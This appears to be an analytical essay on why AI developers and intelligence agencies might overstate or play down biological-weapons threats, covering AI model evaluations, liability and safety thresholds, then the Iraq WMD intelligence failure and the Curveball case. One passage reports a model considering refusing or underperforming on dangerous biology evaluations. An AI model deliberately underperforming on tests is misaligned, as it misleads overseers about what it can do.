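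Customers also give a company reason to play the danger down. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. Even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless users, because attackers are so rare. If one biology user in a million is an attacker, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of harmless users turns away about 10,000 of them for every attacker it could catch. The company hears from the users it turned away but may never learn that it prevented an attack.

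A month after Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter, the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the new model as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. So customers can evidently get a company to loosen its filters, but there is no sign that they got Anthropic to lower its estimate of what the model could do. Anthropic reported in its September system card that it was still restricting dual-use biology research.

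### Liability

Suppose an attacker uses a model to help make a pathogen, and the victims sue the developer. Under American negligence law, the victims would generally have to show that the developer did not take reasonable care, that this contributed to the harm, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. If the developer had already tested the model and concluded that it helps novices make weapons, its report would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A short-sighted lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run such tests, or to write down as little as possible about them.

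Foreseeability matters in regulation too. In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) followed California's SB 53 in defining catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk". A regulator could probably apply that definition more easily to a danger the company had documented than to one it had never examined.

But ignorance is a poor defence if a reasonable developer would have looked. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers, reasoning that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. A formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 shows how a court might reason about an AI test. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the loss L:

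B < P × L

Suppose that testing a model and acting on the result costs $10 million and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage (all three figures are invented). The expected damage, P × L, is $100 million, ten times the burden, so skipping the test is negligent. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so a startup with $1 billion in assets faces an expected loss of at most $100,000, a hundredth of the cost of the precaution. Liability therefore gives a rich company a much stronger reason to test than it gives a poor one.

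By 2025 the leading developers had publicly promised to test for biological dangers, so any of them that didn't would have trouble persuading a jury that this was reasonable. Liability probably gives companies a stronger incentive to test less thoroughly and put less in writing than to skip testing altogether. A plaintiff can easily show that a company ran no test, but it is much harder to show that the company should have spent another month on a test it did run. Precautionary activation may also have a legal advantage, since a company that "cannot rule out" a danger can add protections without creating a record that the danger exists. No court has had to weigh these arguments, because there has been no known AI-assisted biological attack.

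One remedy is to protect developers who test and then act on what they find. American law already does this in other fields. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results out of a lawsuit if it corrects the problems, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, disclose and fix their own violations. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given AI developers a defence in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models.

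The lenders' rule would work badly for biorisk if it kept test results from the government as well as from plaintiffs. A better version would require the company to give its results to a regulator but stop plaintiffs from using a good-faith test as proof of fault. The protection would also have to depend on the quality of the test. Otherwise a company could get it by running an easy test that finds nothing.

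### How a company can understate a danger without lying

McCaslin and colleagues compared AI testing with industries where companies hid what they knew. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Nobody has shown that an AI developer did anything similar with its biology tests. A developer would hardly need to, because a report can be accurate in every sentence and still lead readers to underestimate what a model can do.

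The format of a test can hide a model's progress. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models can fix problems in difficult laboratory protocols. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer from a list. When SecureBio later used a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the two results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and noted that SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI had also stated which format it used, so this looks like an innocent choice that happened to hide an improvement.

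Leaving out a comparison can have the same effect. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini then came out ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had faced the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

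Weak elicitation is harder for a reader to detect. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 specialists who had done the same task, which was to analyse and design RNA sequences. The specialists had two to three hours each. The model had two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 results, estimated that the specialists had received two to ten times the model's resources and suggested that a larger budget might raise its score. The reviewers nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model.

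Refusals can also lower a model's scores, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic mostly avoids this by running its most sensitive tests on a "helpful-only" version without safety training. It acknowledged, however, that even this version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of dangerous biology tasks.

The surest way for a company to avoid reporting a worrying result is not to test, or not to publish what it finds. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed the latest model documentation from eight developers and found nothing about biorisk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, in a section that seemed much shorter than those for its previous models. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less still. The four companies that reported nothing may have run tests privately. If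 they didn't, they were playing the danger down in the sense that includes not looking, even though they made no reassuring statement.

Even Anthropic, the most forthcoming company, was hard to check. In one of its trials for Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic set the line for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of the internet group, which was 25%. Ho and Berg noticed that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range. If the maximum was 100%, the trial could not have found significant additional risk, however much the model helped. Anthropic activated its stronger protections anyway, so the cause was probably careless writing.

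Reed and colleagues measured such gaps with STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They applied it to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies could object. OpenAI's reporting at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

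Every company failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or said what results would have changed its conclusion. These scores measure how well a company described its tests, so a good test with a poor write-up would score badly.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some information secret, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. STREAM allows for this by letting a company show the sensitive details to an independent body, which then publicly vouches for them. But the risk of helping an attacker doesn't explain why a company left out human scores that anyone could look up, or the range of a scoring scale.

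Some of the gaps could make the models look more dangerous than they were. Ho and Berg pointed out that the tests hardly covered hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment. They thought a poor score was good evidence of low risk, but a good score was ambiguous. They concluded that the tests did not strongly show that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but that the danger was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. The evidence was too weak to justify confidence that the models were either safe or dangerous.

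### Vague and changing thresholds

When a company declares a model safe, it means only that the model fell below some threshold, so much depends on where the company sets that threshold and how clearly it defines it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

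All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored 10% or less on allowing for fine-tuning, extra tools and other additions that can make a model more capable after the company has tested it. They did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

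Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also assessed companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. But a developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. The law may even encourage companies to make vague promises. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and the state can more easily prove a violation when the promise is precise.

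OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their biology thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a Medium level. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system had reached that level because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, as a reader noted in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's article. OpenAI's current framework has only the High and Critical levels, and helping experts with a known threat would not by itself reach either. OpenAI had considered Deep Research safe to release anyway, so dropping the Medium level probably removed a warning without weakening any protection.

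Anthropic's timing was more awkward, because it revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 and released Mythos 5 two weeks later, judging that the model fell short of the new threshold. The revision made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, by extending it to disasters on the scale of COVID-19. But the new threshold also depends on whether the model can stand in for a scarce world-leading specialist, and a model can be very dangerous without doing that. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success", but this did not count as crossing the threshold.

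If Anthropic revised the threshold to save itself trouble, it gained little, because it still restricted Fable 5's advanced biology and described the remaining risk as higher than for any previous model. A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed both facts.

There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic followed its own rules that spring. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the policy then in force required the company to publish an analysis of its earlier Mythos model within 30 days of some kinds of internal use, and sooner if limited access for outside customers counted as a public release. This argument depends on how one reads the policy. Anthropic also "refined" its rules for such updates in the May revision.

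### The shift in 2025

Until May 2025 the leading developers said their models did not have dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had argued that their test reports did not support this. To show that a model lacks an ability, a company needs a test that a dangerous model would pass, and its own model must clearly fail it. But the models were scoring at or above human level on most biology tests. On the VCT, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models outscored almost all of them.

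High scores do not prove that a model could help someone build a weapon, for the reasons Ho and Berg gave, but a company cannot use them as evidence that the model couldn't. Stein-Perlman made the same criticism of the developers of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, who had all said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. This is the best evidence that companies played the danger down, because their conclusions went further than their published results supported.

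By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their strongest models might have such abilities. They now based their case for safety on filters to stop misuse and security to stop theft. Stein-Perlman assessed what each had published about these protections:

| Company | Models it said might be dangerous (2025) | Stein-Perlman's view of the evidence on safeguards |
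|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August) | Decent evidence that the filters were robust; security adequate if as described, but with a dubious exception for insiders |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent (July), GPT-5 (August) | Decent evidence on filters; nothing substantive on security |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Almost nothing on filters; believable but inadequate security |
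| xAI | Grok 4 (released in July, acknowledged in August) | Did not explain what its "filters" were; very implausible claim about security |

The shift counts against the simple theory that companies will deny a danger for as long as denial benefits them. Two months earlier, xAI had published nothing about biorisk tests that Ho and Berg could find, and none of their results forced the company to speak up.

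However, admitting the danger had also become easier, because a company with filters in place can say that a model may be dangerous and still release it the same day. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that where it already has the necessary protections, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but safety then depends on the protections, and a company that wants to sound reassuring has more reason to overrate them.

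Anthropic's case shows how an assurance about safeguards can go wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. That period probably included February, when Anthropic relied on its safeguards to rate the risk from known weapons as very low. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap by then, the rating was an honest mistake. Anthropic also reported the lapse itself, in a document it knew journalists would read. A company intent on playing down its risks would have avoided doing that.

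### The all-clear for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had something to gain from this judgment, because under its policy a CB-2 finding would have required it to extend strong protections to more uses, and it was then inviting biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

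Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the main results that Anthropic published in support. Teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the other thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

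These figures suggest that the model was a very useful research assistant. Anthropic based its case for the all-clear on the quality of the work. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated came from a team with bacteriophage expertise, which suggests that specialists still mattered. The model also cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were.

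The low feasibility scores may partly reflect the conditions of the exercise. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic traced to particular products and tools and thought were not necessarily due to the model. If the tools hindered the teams, the scores understate what a team with better tools could achieve. An attacker with months to work could fix such problems.

The results are also difficult to compare with earlier ones. In June, Anthropic asked teams using Mythos 5 to protect rice against an engineered fungus, and graders estimated that equivalent work would take an average of 72.5 days without AI. The later estimate of 15 days was for a different problem, so the drop does not mean that the newer model is worse. Two of the three teams of general biologists in the June exercise beat all three teams that included specialists, which Anthropic called its strongest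 single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability. When Anthropic used the rice problem again for Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Only six biologists took part in the first exercise and five in the second, so one good or bad team could have changed the result.

For some models, Anthropic has relied heavily on comparison with the previous model. It cleared Opus 5.5 in September partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This is reasonable for any one model, but many modest improvements can add up to a dangerous model. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but he doubted that Anthropic's method would reveal when a later model was about to cross it.

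Outside confirmation was limited. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release under an agreement that covered AI research and development but not biology.

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 is probably right, and the company did not hide the results that pointed the other way. But, as Mowshowitz complained, it still had not made clear how much higher the scores would have had to be for it to reach the opposite conclusion. Reed and colleagues had already found this weakness in all three reports they examined in 2025.

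## What pushes intelligence agencies to overstate a threat or to play it down?

Intelligence agencies get blamed for dangers they miss, and part of their funding depends on there being dangers to watch. They also work for political leaders who may already have chosen a policy. These pressures can bias their assessments, but the commercial motives that might sway an AI company mostly don't apply, because agencies have no products to sell or launch.

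An agency's exaggeration is easy to confuse with a leader's, because the public usually hears from the leader. American agencies pool their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) produces similar assessments. A president or prime minister then decides what to tell the public. Leaders may repeat the assessment, repeat it without the agencies' doubts, or go beyond it. The agencies have inflated a danger only if their own assessment exaggerated it.

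### Blame for missed warnings

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 litres and to arming bombs and missile warheads with it. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the agencies had been so wrong about Iraq in 2002. Its *Case Study* (2005) attributes part of the error to the earlier underestimate. Having underestimated Iraq once, analysts began to demand proof that it had no weapons, and when they found no weapons, they assumed Iraq was hiding them. The CIA told one senior policymaker that UN inspectors had searched for mobile biological plants for years without success, and that this indicated the plants were "well hidden".

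The attacks of 11 September 2001 made intelligence agencies more afraid of missing a threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that a deputy director of the CIA's terrorism analysis office told senators about intense pressure before the Iraq war and said, "We couldn't afford not to get it right."

British analysts had a similar habit. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed their work in 2004 and found signs that the JIC had estimated Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so, as quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of the later Chilcot inquiry's report. A worst-case estimate, like an AI company's statement that it cannot rule out a danger, is honest if readers know that it describes the worst case, but the JIC's readers sometimes didn't know this.

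Butler thought much better of the JIC's nuclear assessments from the same years, which he found balanced and open about past mistakes. The committee presumably feared blame just as much when writing about nuclear weapons, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. Butler pointed out that biological and chemical programmes are harder to assess because they can use ordinary civilian materials. With less evidence to check their suspicions against, analysts can more easily go wrong.

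### Budgets and missions

The political scientist Benjamin Friedman attributes threat inflation to interest groups in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of American military intervention. He defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. A speaker can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a terrible possibility without mentioning how unlikely it is.

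Friedman argues that few people have the means to find out what a foreign army or a distant terrorist group is doing, and that an ordinary citizen would gain almost nothing from trying. Organisations whose work depends on the threat gain a great deal, so they collect the information, hire the experts and make the case. Biodefence spending shows the imbalance. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* puts US spending at about $7 billion a year in the late 2000s. That was about $23 for each of some 300 million Americans, too little to be worth anyone's time to dispute. A hypothetical laboratory receiving $20 million of it would have had a strong reason to defend the programme.

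The government's reaction to a threat should therefore depend on who gains from the response and who pays for it:

| Who gains from a response | Who pays for it | What Friedman expects |
|---|---|---|
| A few organisations, a lot | Everyone, a little | An expensive and aggressive response |
| Everyone, a little | A few organisations, a lot | Little response |
| A few organisations, a lot | A few others, a lot | Controversy and a more balanced debate |
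| Everyone, a little | Everyone, a little | Indifference |

The scheme predicts neglect as well as alarm. It also predicts delay, because groups formed around an old threat keep promoting it after it fades, while a new threat has no organised groups promoting it yet. Friedman goes further and argues that national errors about threats come mainly from leaders who deliberately mislead the public. He thinks scholars prefer to blame honest misperception partly because correcting it gives them a useful job.

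Official counts of foreign biological weapons programmes are a partial test of his theory. American officials said in the late 1980s that four states had offensive programmes in 1972 and that ten did by 1989. They raised the number to 12 in 1997 and 13 in 2001. It then fell as the government took Libya, Iraq and Cuba off the list. South Africa had been quietly dropped in 1995. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological arms control who assembled these figures, thinks four or five was a better estimate for the 1970s and 1980s. He believes the true number stayed roughly flat while officials, academics and journalists described a constant rise.

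The officials' later wording supports him. In January 2007 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Michael Maples, told Congress that North Korea had a biotechnical infrastructure that "could support" the production of biological agents, and that China's was advanced enough to develop and produce them. Iran and Syria were the only countries he said outright were pursuing biological weapons. Leitenberg points out that much of what Maples said about North Korea and China would also have been true of the United States and most of Europe.

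The falling count doesn't prove that the earlier one was inflated, however. South Africa had a programme and closed it, and Iraq had once had a large one. Removing three countries from 13 is also a cut of less than a quarter, although Leitenberg describes it as essentially a third. The agencies probably did count too many countries in the 1980s and 1990s, but nobody outside them can say by how many.

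The decline doesn't fit Friedman's theory well, at least as an account of the intelligence agencies. The government appropriated $64 billion for biodefence in the years after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If budgets had determined the estimates, the agencies would probably have kept their count of hostile programmes high during those years.

Officials mostly justified the spending by the danger from terrorists, and here too the strongest warnings came from outside the intelligence agencies. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) records that in January 2005 Senator Bill Frist, who had co-written the law that began the spending, predicted an "inevitable" attack at some time in the next ten years. No large attack took place in that period. Jeffrey Runge, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in July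 2008 that a biological weapon was within terrorists' reach. That December, a commission set up by Congress accepted the intelligence agencies' view that terrorists' abilities in this area were "rudimentary". Friedman's theory therefore fits the departments and politicians with programmes to fund better than the analysts who assessed the threat.

Leitenberg explains part of the gap by separating vulnerability from threat. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its consequences. It took the likelihoods largely from experts' subjective judgments, because there was little intelligence about groups working on the agents. The exercise could show how badly an attack might hurt the country, but not that anyone was preparing one. Uplift tests of AI models also cannot show whether there is an attacker.

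Exaggeration can also do harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then tried to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and failed. Leitenberg takes such failures as evidence that the threat was small. That was reasonable for the groups and tools he was describing, but he was writing around 2009, and his evidence cannot establish what a group could do with better help.

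### Leaders who need support for a policy

Political scientists often argue that democracies avoid foolish wars because open debate exposes bad arguments, an idea they call the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why open debate failed to do this before the invasion of Iraq. He offered four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution. A speaker may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, hold reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, or make a series of worst-case claims about unrelated matters. A speaker may also reason in a circle, as officials did when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

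A run of worst-case claims is the most useful sign of deliberate exaggeration for outsiders, because they can spot it without seeing secret evidence. If honest analysts are as likely to err high as low, their errors on five unrelated questions will all be too high only once in 32 times. But the sign can mislead if the same assumption lies behind all five answers. The WMD Commission found that analysts assumed Saddam must have kept his weapons, which could have produced a series of high estimates about Iraq without any dishonesty.

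Kaufmann named five causes of the failure. The Bush administration changed the question from how to contain a regional aggressor to how to stop a direct attack on the United States. It controlled the intelligence agencies and publicised the analyses that suited it. People gave the White House more credit than its critics, whatever the quality of the arguments. The press, the opposition party and independent experts did not provide an effective check. Finally, the shock of 11 September may have made the public less sceptical. Only this last cause was specific to that time, so Kaufmann thought similar failures could happen again.

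Secrecy gave the administration much of this advantage. Rockefeller (2008), the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that the executive branch could declassify a helpful report whenever it liked, while anyone who disclosed the contrary evidence risked prosecution. Tony Blair's government used secrecy more openly as a selling point. While his staff were preparing a public dossier on Iraq in September 2002, a press officer, Daniel Pruce, suggested issuing it in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name to make it more interesting to the media. He added that the more they advertised that unsupported assertions came from intelligence, "the better". Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, quotes the exchange in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

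Leaders sometimes politicise intelligence, bending it to support a policy, even though pressuring the agencies risks a scandal and they could ignore an estimate they dislike. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argued that leaders take this risk when they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and have to win support at home. Intelligence is then uniquely persuasive because the public assumes that the agencies know things nobody else does. Leaders who don't need to win such support have little reason to pressure the agencies.

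Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, in which leaders try to change particular conclusions by offering rewards or threatening punishment, from indirect politicisation, in which they signal what they would like to hear. He tested his theory on three pairs of cases: the Johnson administration first ignoring and later politicising intelligence on Vietnam, the Nixon and Ford administrations politicising intelligence on Soviet strategic forces, and the American and British governments making their cases for war in Iraq. He found that domestic politics explained how leaders treated intelligence better than their personalities or how the agencies were organised.

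In his FPRI essay, Rovner argues that pressure from above in the summer of 2002 made the American and British estimates of Iraq more ominous and removed most of their doubts. Kaufmann blames the agencies even less, writing that the errors "did not result from mistakes by U.S. intelligence agencies". Neither account fully fits the biological claims, which depended heavily on one man.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

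American officials gave the codename Curveball to an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. The National Security Archive (2007) identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, that one plant had been producing them since 1997, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service passed about 100 reports from him to other American agencies.

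The Germans would not let the Americans question the defector. He spoke to the Germans in Arabic and English, they wrote up his answers in German, and the DIA's officers translated the reports into English, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. The DIA's officers did not try to check whether he was telling the truth. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging him was the analysts' job. The analysts found his story detailed and technically sound, and it fitted what they already believed.

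As the reports accumulated, the agencies became more certain:

- In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested production, and that they could not confirm it.
- In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents.
- In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units.
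- In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants, but three other people had supplied only one report each. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts started using it again two months later. Another withdrew his story after the war.

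Readers who thought there were several independent witnesses were understandably more confident than they should have been. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the plants are as likely to exist as not, and that any one witness is twice as likely to describe them if they are real. Four independent witnesses would double the odds four times, raising the probability to 94%. One witness would raise it to only 67%, however often he repeated himself.

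People inside the agencies had doubts about Curveball almost from the beginning, and the WMD Commission was able to follow what became of them:

| Date | The doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American official to meet Curveball before the war thought he had a terrible hangover, and noticed his excellent English after the Germans had said he spoke none | The official warned CIA colleagues informally; his concern about the hangover reached supervisors in writing on 4 February 2003 |
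| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route Curveball said the trailers took | Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The service still officially backed his reports, and the analysts kept their confidence in him |
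| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that he was "crazy" and might be a fabricator | The representative said his service would deny this in public; the division chief passed it on but assumed there was plenty of other evidence |
| December 2002 | A CIA officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly checked him | The CIA's lead analyst on the subject prevailed, and an official's summary of the meeting played down the doubts |
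| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad warned that nobody had been able to verify his information | The information stayed in the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing for the UN |

The criticism became milder as it moved up the CIA and from conversation into writing. The division chief said he warned both the deputy director and Tenet before Powell spoke. The deputy director did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. Powell spent several days removing doubtful material from his speech but never learned of the problem. On 5 February 2003 he told the Security Council about "biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails".

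Several motives could have kept the doubts about Curveball from travelling further. The lead analyst had vouched for him for years, and the Germans did not want public embarrassment. When a CIA office complained that nobody had vetted him, a DIA official replied in an internal email that the "CIA is up to their old tricks". The clearest sign of politics came the day before Powell's speech, when the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons answered a message of concern from the American who had met Curveball. The deputy chief wrote that war was coming "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", and that those in power probably had little interest in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about, the Los Angeles Times reported. But he added that, in the interest of truth, they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning.

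After the invasion, American troops found two trailers that the CIA said were probably mobile biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen. The men Curveball had named as designers of the programme had never heard of him. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began there, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the six-foot wall that would have blocked the trailers. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

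It suspected Curveball had lied to win asylum. In 2005 he still insisted his story was true, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had invented it to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

The CIA was slow to admit the mistake. One analyst who had investigated in Iraq told his managers in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst said the agency later asked him to leave the unit. By March 2005 the unit had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme. An agency evidently has a motive to defend its earlier claims, whether or not anyone wanted it to make them.

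### What the inquiries found about pressure

The official inquiries agreed that the intelligence was bad and mostly found that politicians had not corrupted it. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had no evidence that officials tried to coerce or press analysts to change their judgments. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion in 2005, even though it defined politicisation broadly enough to include analysts bending their work to please leaders without being asked. In Britain, the Butler review found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence", according to PBS (2004).

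The inquiries did find a good deal of influence short of an order. The WMD Commission said some analysts felt that challenging the accepted view would be unwelcome. Department of Energy officials told it that nobody had pressed them to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but one said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Butler thought Blair's language might have given the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, according to RFE/RL (2004). He wanted future heads of the JIC to be "demonstrably beyond influence", as the Acronym Institute noted. Peter Hennessy recalled in an article for the British Academy that Lord Hutton, a judge who held an earlier inquiry, thought suggestions from Blair's press staff might have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC's chairman.

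Critics disputed the findings that cleared the administration from the start. Democrats on the Senate committee signed its 2004 report but objected that senior officials had announced their conclusions before the analysts delivered theirs. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons, more than a month before the estimate existed. In *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*, Pfiffner rejects the implication that the administration was an innocent victim of poor intelligence. He argues that it accepted findings it liked without question and challenged or bypassed the agencies when it disliked what they wrote.

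The inquiries also had limits that favoured the politicians. Bush did not authorise his commission to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee postponed that subject until after its 2004 report. The investigators relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their minds. Analysts might not want to admit that it had, and those who had gradually absorbed what their superiors wanted might not know. But the commission had some evidence that the CIA's conformity was not limited to Iraq. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the CIA's weapons analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% of analysts across the agency.

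In 2008 the Senate committee returned to the politicians' statements and approved a much harsher report by ten votes to five. Rockefeller told the Senate that officials had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent. He also acknowledged that many of their statements had matched what the agencies were telling them. He listed areas where they had not, including Iraq's supposed partnership with al-Qaeda, its chemical production and its underground weapons facilities, but he did not list the biological programme separately.

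The agencies made the error on biology themselves, and the dates are evidence against both Kaufmann and Rovner. Curveball's reports began to raise the estimates in 2000, under President Clinton, and CIA analysts were already asserting that production was under way in October 2001, months before the pressure Rovner describes. Politics better explains why so few people wanted to re-examine the intelligence once war was coming, and why the public version was so confident. The White House had asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before anyone had ordered the secret estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents agree, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the estimate's main conclusions.

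### Reasons to play a threat down

Leaders who might exaggerate one country's weapons may prefer not to mention another's. Leitenberg writes that Israel "almost certainly" had an offensive biological programme for many years, yet the United States never put it on its list of countries with such programmes. Israel has not joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so Washington could not have accused it of breaking that treaty, but the list was supposed to include any country with a programme. The obvious explanation for the omission is that Israel is an ally. If Leitenberg is right, the official count missed Israel's programme, though it was probably still too high overall.

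A government that announces a danger also has to act on it. Under an American law of 1991, for example, the president must impose sanctions after determining that a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons. A formal finding, unlike a suspicion, can therefore end a trade relationship or a treaty, so the officials who read an agency's reports may keep asking for more proof.

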